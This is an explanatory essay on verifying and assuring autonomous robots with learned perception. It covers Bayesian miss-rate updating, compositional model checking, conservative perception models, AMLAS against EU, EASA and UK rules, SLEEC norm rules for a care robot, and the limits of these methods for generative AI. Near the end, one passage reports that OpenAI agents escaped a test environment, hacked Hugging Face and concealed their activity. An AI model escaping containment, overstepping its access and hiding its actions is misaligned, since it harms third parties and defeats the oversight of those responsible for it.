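The delivery robot shows how the updating works. Before deployment, its engineers describe their belief about the miss rate in checked cases as a Beta(1, 99) distribution. This has a mean of 1/(1 + 99), or 1 percent, and carries about as much weight as 100 earlier cases. The robot then meets 100 dangers in which the check passes, and the network misses five. Bayes' rule adds the 5 misses to the first number and the 95 detections to the second:

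Beta(1 + 5, 99 + 95) = Beta(6, 194).

The new mean is 6/200, or 3 percent. This is halfway between the old estimate of 1 percent and the 5 percent rate in the new data, because each counts as 100 cases. When the robot repeats the risk calculation, it gets 0.0024, which is above the promised 0.001, so it has to slow down, wait for help or use another controller.

The mean is uncertain, since a miss rate anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent would fit this evidence. The starting belief also depends on judgement. If one engineer weights the earlier tests as 50 cases and another as 200, the updated mean could be anything from 2.3 to 3.7 percent.

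*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023), which Calinescu co-wrote, carries such ranges through the whole analysis. For events that happen regularly, experts supply a range of starting estimates and a range of weights. For events the robot has never experienced, such as wrecking itself, they supply only a few bounds, for example an 88 percent chance that the rate is below some tiny figure. The method then finds the lowest and highest estimates consistent with those bounds and with the time passed without an accident. The model checker turns the ranges for individual events into ranges for the mission's risk and energy use.

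They tried this on a simulated underwater robot that inspects and cleans the chains holding floating wind turbines in place. The chance of mission failure could not exceed 5 percent, and the robot had to keep enough energy to finish. At the third chain, all eight plans met these limits. After one failed cleaning attempt, seven did, and after a second, only five did. The robot chose one of those five and cleaned the chain on its third attempt. Each additional remaining chain doubled the number of plans to check, which slowed the analysis.

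Zhao and colleagues state that their method applies where the system's true state is observable, as it is when the underwater robot detects that a cleaning attempt has failed. This seriously limits the method's use for perception. When the delivery robot's network misses a danger, the robot records "clear", and nothing in the record marks the miss. To learn that there were 5 misses in 100 dangers, somebody has to identify all 100, which at the invented rates would mean checking about 1,250 decisions.

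A collision reveals a miss, but most misses may not cause one. Suppose that only one of the five misses causes a collision and the other four go unnoticed. The robot then counts 1 miss and 95 detections, and its estimate becomes Beta(2, 194), with a mean of 1.02 percent. The true rate among those cases was 5 percent, so the update has reinforced the original error. A second sensor could catch some of the unnoticed misses, provided that it does not fail in the same conditions. People could also label a sample of recordings, but too late to affect the decisions in that sample. Runtime verification therefore depends on how reliably errors are discovered, and a safety case that relies on it should describe how this is done.

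Other researchers have tried to repair the network as well as the estimate. *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025) presents a monitor that examines a window of recent inputs, and a redundant component that lets the system keep predicting during a repair.

### Several models at once

One Markov chain can rarely model a whole system. ULTIMATE, which Calinescu runs within ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, aims to verify several models of different kinds together. Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* with a robot arm that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat.

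One model gives the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds, so it has to represent continuous time. Another describes how a learned component estimates whether the person is content. The component has a fast classifier, a slower and more accurate one, and a check that determines when to use the slower one as well. A third model covers the software that sets how often to use each classifier. The last describes the dressing itself, in which the robot must choose whether to dress the person quickly or slowly.

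The accuracy of the monitoring depends on how often it uses each classifier, but the software sets those proportions based on the accuracy, so ULTIMATE has to solve both models together. It works out which models depend on which, plans the order of the calculations, and runs them with existing model checkers and numerical solvers. It can also estimate the models' inputs from logs and expert knowledge, using Bayesian and other methods.

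The dressing model treats the person's true state as hidden, so the robot can act only on the classifiers' outputs. This is more realistic than assuming that the robot always knows whether it was right. But the example still uses fixed numbers for each classifier's accuracy in each true state. If those numbers are wrong, the error spreads to every model that depends on them.

### Error rates that change with the situation

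The main objection to the approach is that an error rate from a test set is an average, and the system may spend its time in situations that are worse than average. Suppose that the delivery robot's network misses 0.5 percent of checked dangers in daylight and 3 percent at dusk. If four-fifths of the test cases were in daylight, the average is 1 percent. For a robot that works only at dusk, the actual risk is three times the calculated one, even though the network is the same.

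Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, separate two sources of error. Any rate measured on a finite sample is uncertain, and the true rate varies even within a single state of the model. For example, a state might cover every distance from 40 to 45 metres, even though the network detects obstacles better at 40 than at 45. Ignoring either source of error can lead to the conclusion that an unsafe system is safe.

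They divide the possible situations into bins and give each bin a range of detection rates. Each range starts as a statistical confidence interval. To be 95 percent sure that 40 intervals are all correct, for example, they would require 99.875 percent confidence in each one. They then widen each range by an estimate of how much the detection rate changes inside the bin. Smaller bins need less widening but contain less data, so their confidence intervals are wider before this adjustment.

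The researchers tested the method on automatic emergency braking in a driving simulator, with a modern object detector and about 181,000 images. The car crashed in 330 of 500 separate trials, which began 50 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second. The new method produced a range containing the true safety probability at every bin width, while a model that used single error rates never did. When the researchers left out the widening step, only small bins gave valid results.

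This is strong evidence against single error rates, although the model that failed came from Badithela and colleagues, not from York. DeepDECS is open to the same objection because it uses one set of rates for each true class and check result, however far away the other robot is. Cleaveland and colleagues also fault a 2023 paper that Calinescu co-wrote for not allowing for variation within a state, though it did compute confidence intervals. Their proof assumes that the widening is large enough. They report that this largely held in their experiments and leave the theory for future work. The ranges can become so wide that a safe system cannot be shown to meet its limit.

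*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) takes another approach, using a separate perception model for each environmental condition. The delivery robot would have one set of error rates for daylight and another for dusk. Engineers would need labelled data for both, and the robot would need a reliable way to tell which condition it was in. Neither method supplies error rates for conditions missing from the data, so a team that has tested only in summer still has to keep its robot indoors when it snows, or collect new data first.

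## How does this position compare with regulation, and does it extend to generative AI?

Somebody with legal authority has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, and how they decide depends on the kind of rule they apply. A prescriptive rule might require a manufacturer to test its stop-sign detector on 10,000 pictures, a tenth of them taken at night. A goal-setting rule would require the manufacturer to show that the car obeys stop signs at least as reliably as a careful driver, and let it choose the evidence. An inspector can quickly check compliance with the prescriptive rule, but the manufacturer could satisfy it using only pictures of German signs, even if the car will be driven in another country. The goal-setting rule addresses the danger itself, but the inspector has to judge whether the manufacturer's argument is sound.

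Calinescu and colleagues favour setting goals, and AMLAS leaves the team to propose and defend most of the pass marks. McDermid and colleagues describe the existing standards for autonomous systems as mostly goal-setting too. They criticise other generic frameworks, such as the guidelines of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, for generally lacking objective criteria for compliance. That criticism is fair, but it could also be made of AMLAS.

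### Official use of AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues write that AMLAS has supported guidance for defence, healthcare and cars. They cite an introductory guide from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, supplementary guidance on AMLAS from the NHS, and ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification on AI in road vehicles.

None of these documents makes AMLAS compulsory. The defence guide explains assurance to newcomers, and the NHS guidance helps people who have chosen AMLAS apply it to health software. An NHS standard, DCB0129, requires makers of health software to write a clinical safety case, but they can do so without AMLAS. ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary. McDermid and colleagues describe their work as shaping healthcare regulations, but they cite a review of whether AMLAS suits healthcare, not a regulation.

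York researchers also advise government directly. The university helped to write HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance Framework* (2023), a set of recommendations to the Department for Transport on regulating low-speed automated vehicles, though according to its disclaimer they may not reflect the department's views. A national research programme has appointed Calinescu an "AI Champion" to help introduce responsible AI in the NHS. Neither role gives the York group's methods legal force.

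### Three sets of rules

Britain has no general law on AI safety. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers powers to make AI safety regulations, but they had not used these powers by October, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). Manufacturers therefore deal mainly with the law for their own sector. The table compares the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 with the European Union's AI Act and with guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

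| Rules | Lifecycle stages | Safety argument | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Data, development and testing, with risk management throughout | Not required; the provider compiles technical documentation and undergoes or performs a conformity assessment | Monitoring plan, logs, reports of serious incidents |
| EASA guidance | All, from data to the model installed on the aircraft | No single argument; the applicant shows how it meets each objective | Recording of data for continuing safety assessment |
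| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | None by name; the Act concerns the whole vehicle | Not specified in the Act, which leaves the detailed requirements to regulations | Continuing duties on the company; suspension, fines and incident investigations |

The AI Act is closest to the York view in its requirements for data. Data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. They must also reflect the geographical setting where the system will be used, so a provider that trained a high-risk system only on data from another country would have to justify that choice. But the Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own safety laws, so these requirements would not apply directly to the stop-sign detector. For most of the listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, the provider assesses its own compliance. The high-risk duties were due to apply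 from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

EASA's guidance has the most in common with AMLAS, because it covers a learned component from its requirements and data through to its implementation on the aircraft's computer. The 2024 edition covers systems that assist or work with people, but not yet more advanced automation. The guidance is not legally binding, although the agency proposed more formal specifications in November 2025.

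The British Act sets the clearest safety goal. It requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, the same benchmark as in the AMLAS stop-sign example. A manufacturer could use AMLAS to support its application, but the Act does not require it to examine how its engineers collected their data. Calinescu and colleagues would therefore find each regime incomplete. The AI Act and EASA call for much of the right evidence but do not require a single argument connecting it. The British Act sets a goal for the whole vehicle and leaves the evidence to be settled later.

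### Rules about more than physical safety

A care robot can avoid every collision and still treat its user badly, for example by calling in strangers against the user's wishes. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how to turn such concerns into SLEEC requirements, which are rules written precisely enough for a tool to check. The process starts from laws such as the AI Act and broader principles such as respect for autonomy. Lawyers, ethicists, users and engineers then choose something observable to stand for each principle, such as whether the user assents, and write a rule about it. If they can't find a workable combination of rules and robot capabilities, the developers should stop.

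The paper's example is ALMI, a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and can call for help in an emergency. In plain English, two of its rules are:

- **R2:** when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3:** when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

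Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help. R3 then forbids a call until 12:04. At 12:01 the smoke alarm sounds, and R2 requires a call by 12:03, so the robot must break one of the rules. If the alarm had sounded at 12:03, the robot could have obeyed both by calling between 12:04 and 12:05. People reading the rules could easily miss a conflict that depends on a minute or two.

A toolkit called SLEEC-TK finds it by translating the rules into a formal language for processes that react to events over time. A model checker then examines the rules in pairs, searching for a sequence of events after which no action satisfies both. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to 1 minute. (Their discussion gives the original ban as 3 minutes, although the printed rule says 4. The conflict exists either way.)

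With this change, R2 always leaves at least a minute for the call after the ban ends. But the robot may still have to wait up to a minute while the kitchen burns. Letting a smoke alarm override the user's refusal might be a better repair, but a consistency check can't determine which repair the stakeholders should prefer.

R3 also fails when the user is unconscious, because an unconscious person does not assent either. Read literally, the rule forbids the robot to call for help for four minutes, when the user may need it most. A second method, LEGOS, checks the rules as a whole, and Calinescu and colleagues report that it finds them over-restrictive for the robot's purpose. LEGOS can detect this only if somebody has written down what the robot must remain able to do, and it can test whether the rules prevent a harm only if somebody has listed that harm.

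Mistakes like these seem to be common. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) asked eight people, including a lawyer, a doctor, an ethicist and two engineers, to write rules for several systems. The tool found 40 problems in their 233 rules. The participants also struggled with its reports, which listed the value of every sensor reading at every moment. A new version removed more than 80 percent of these values from its reports on conflicts, and all four people who tried both versions solved problems faster with the new one. According to *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025), people without technical training also find it difficult to interpret the counterexamples from *SLEEC-TK*'s underlying model checker.

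Even the word "unless" can be ambiguous, as in a rule that a robot must open the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) argues that earlier formal versions, which treated "unless" as a kind of "or", are logically inconsistent when a rule has several exceptions, and it replaces the word with explicit if-then-else steps. In the language Calinescu and colleagues use, the outermost exception that applies always takes priority. This removes the ambiguity for a computer, but a lawyer writing a rule still has to know the convention.

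Checking that the rules are consistent also doesn't show that the robot will obey them. Calinescu and colleagues treat that as a separate verification stage, which again faces the problem of perception. The robot uses speech recognition to learn whether the user assents, so if it mishears "no" as "yes", it can follow R3 perfectly and still override the user's wishes. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which gives such rules a logical form, concludes that a full ethical review of the whole system remains essential. That conclusion is more convincing than the claim by Calinescu and colleagues that an approach like theirs is "the only way" to make agents act as a person following the norms would, because they don't compare their approach with others.

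### Steps beyond image classifiers

Paterson and colleagues say in a footnote that AMLAS is mainly for traditional components, such as networks that classify images, and not for generative AI such as large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can attempt almost any task put to them in words. In their plans for extending AMLAS, they mention reinforcement learning, unsupervised learning and some newer techniques, but not language models. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) treats these models' tendency to produce plausible falsehoods as an open challenge for safety-critical use.

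One step towards covering them is to describe systems better. Industries usually rank autonomous systems on a single scale of independence from people, and the scales differ between industries. A "Level 3" car relies on a human to take over, but under one maritime scale a "Level 3" ship does not. McDermid and colleagues questioned such levels in 2024 because a car that shares control with a driver may be riskier than one that needs no driver.

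*INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single scale with eight, each running from 0 to 5. Two describe the system's design: how little the developers specified, and how well the system adapts. Two cover the range and complexity of its tasks, and two cover the variety of its surroundings and how fast they change. The last two measure how far it can work without human intervention or supervision. The stop-sign detector would score about 3 for underspecification, because it learns most of its requirements from labelled pictures. An agent that receives little more than high-level objectives would score 5.

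INSYTE has 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible profiles, so it can distinguish systems that a single scale would group together. Porter and colleagues suggest that developers could also use INSYTE to show that a product meets the OECD's definition of an AI system, which the AI Act largely follows. But none of the eight scales measures harm, so an agent that recommends films and one that adjusts drug doses could have the same profile, even though they need very different amounts of evidence.

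SAFER-ADS addresses frontier AI directly. The University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) announced a £460,000 grant for the project, led by Simon Burton with Calinescu on the team. The team planned to use simulated environments to study how the most advanced models could work safely within a complete automated driving system. They wanted to learn what happens when engineers extend assurance from a narrow component, such as an object classifier, to an AI system that does much more of the driving. They also planned to write a safety case compatible with existing automotive standards. This is the right experiment for the question, but a good result would not automatically carry over to a chatbot, because a driving system operates on roads, under traffic laws and with a limited set of controls.

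*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, with Calinescu and others, 2026) proposes a formal way to describe the conditions in which a system can operate safely. A structural causal model represents each quantity as the result of its causes, so an engineer can change one cause and calculate what follows. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) explains that the usual predictive models are not enough because they learn what tends to happen together, whereas safety engineers need to know what would happen if conditions changed.

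To illustrate the difference, suppose that a fleet of cars has 2 collisions per 10,000 trips in clear weather and 1 per 10,000 in fog, because the cars halve their speed in fog. A model that has only learned to predict collisions from the weather would correctly associate fog with fewer collisions. If the company let its cars drive at full speed in fog, that prediction would be dangerously wrong. A causal model would represent the effect of fog on the cameras separately from its effect on speed, so engineers could use it to estimate the collision risk of driving at full speed in fog.

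Zou and colleagues illustrate their method by identifying hazards and deriving safety requirements for automated driving. The method could help a team state where its car is safe, if the team includes the important causes and connects them correctly. Engineers can at least begin a list of causes for a car with weather, speed, sensors and other road users, but nobody knows how to begin one for a generative model that people might ask about anything.

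### Assumptions that fail for a general-purpose model

The first assumption that fails for generative AI is that the system has a bounded operational domain. The stop-sign team could list 1,728 combinations of weather, light and damage because it knew what the detector was for. A company that releases a general-purpose language model doesn't know whether people will use it to summarise a contract, plan a holiday or ask about a child's fever, so it has no definite operational space for its data to cover completely and no single set of hazards from which to derive safety requirements.

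A hospital can restore part of the boundary by using the model only to book appointments. It can then identify hazards, such as giving an urgent case a date in three weeks, and test for them. But patients can still type anything, including a description of a heart attack, so the hospital also needs a dependable way to recognise messages that fall outside the model's job.

The hospital probably also lacks the evidence for the middle stages of AMLAS, since another company chose the training data and trained the model, and may replace it with a new version next month. The AI Act deals with this partly by requiring providers of general-purpose models to document the model and give information to companies that build on it. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks. Such documents help, but they can't show that the training data were relevant to the hospital's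 task, because nobody selected the data for that task.

Errors are also harder to measure in generated text. An image either contains a stop sign or it doesn't, so engineers can count errors and put the rates into a Markov chain. But two doctors may disagree about whether a paragraph of advice is safe, and a reply can be accurate in every sentence but leave out an important warning. Local robustness no longer has an obvious definition either. "Take the tablets with food" and "Take the tablets without food" differ by only three letters, but a good model should not treat them as the same.

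The four sets of inputs in the 2019 lifecycle survey describe what may reach a component, but agents add a difficulty because their own actions can change what reaches them next. Rough recounts that, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment during an evaluation, gained access to the internet, hacked the company Hugging Face and took steps to conceal their activity. An operational domain written for the test would no longer have described the agents' environment after they escaped.

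SLEEC requirements may help here, because an agent must act through identifiable events such as sending an email or running a command. Developers could write a rule that forbids an agent from sending a patient's records outside the hospital unless a doctor approves, and then block any email that breaks it. The rule would not stop the agent from giving bad advice in a conversation, and it would work only if the developers had found every way the records could leave.
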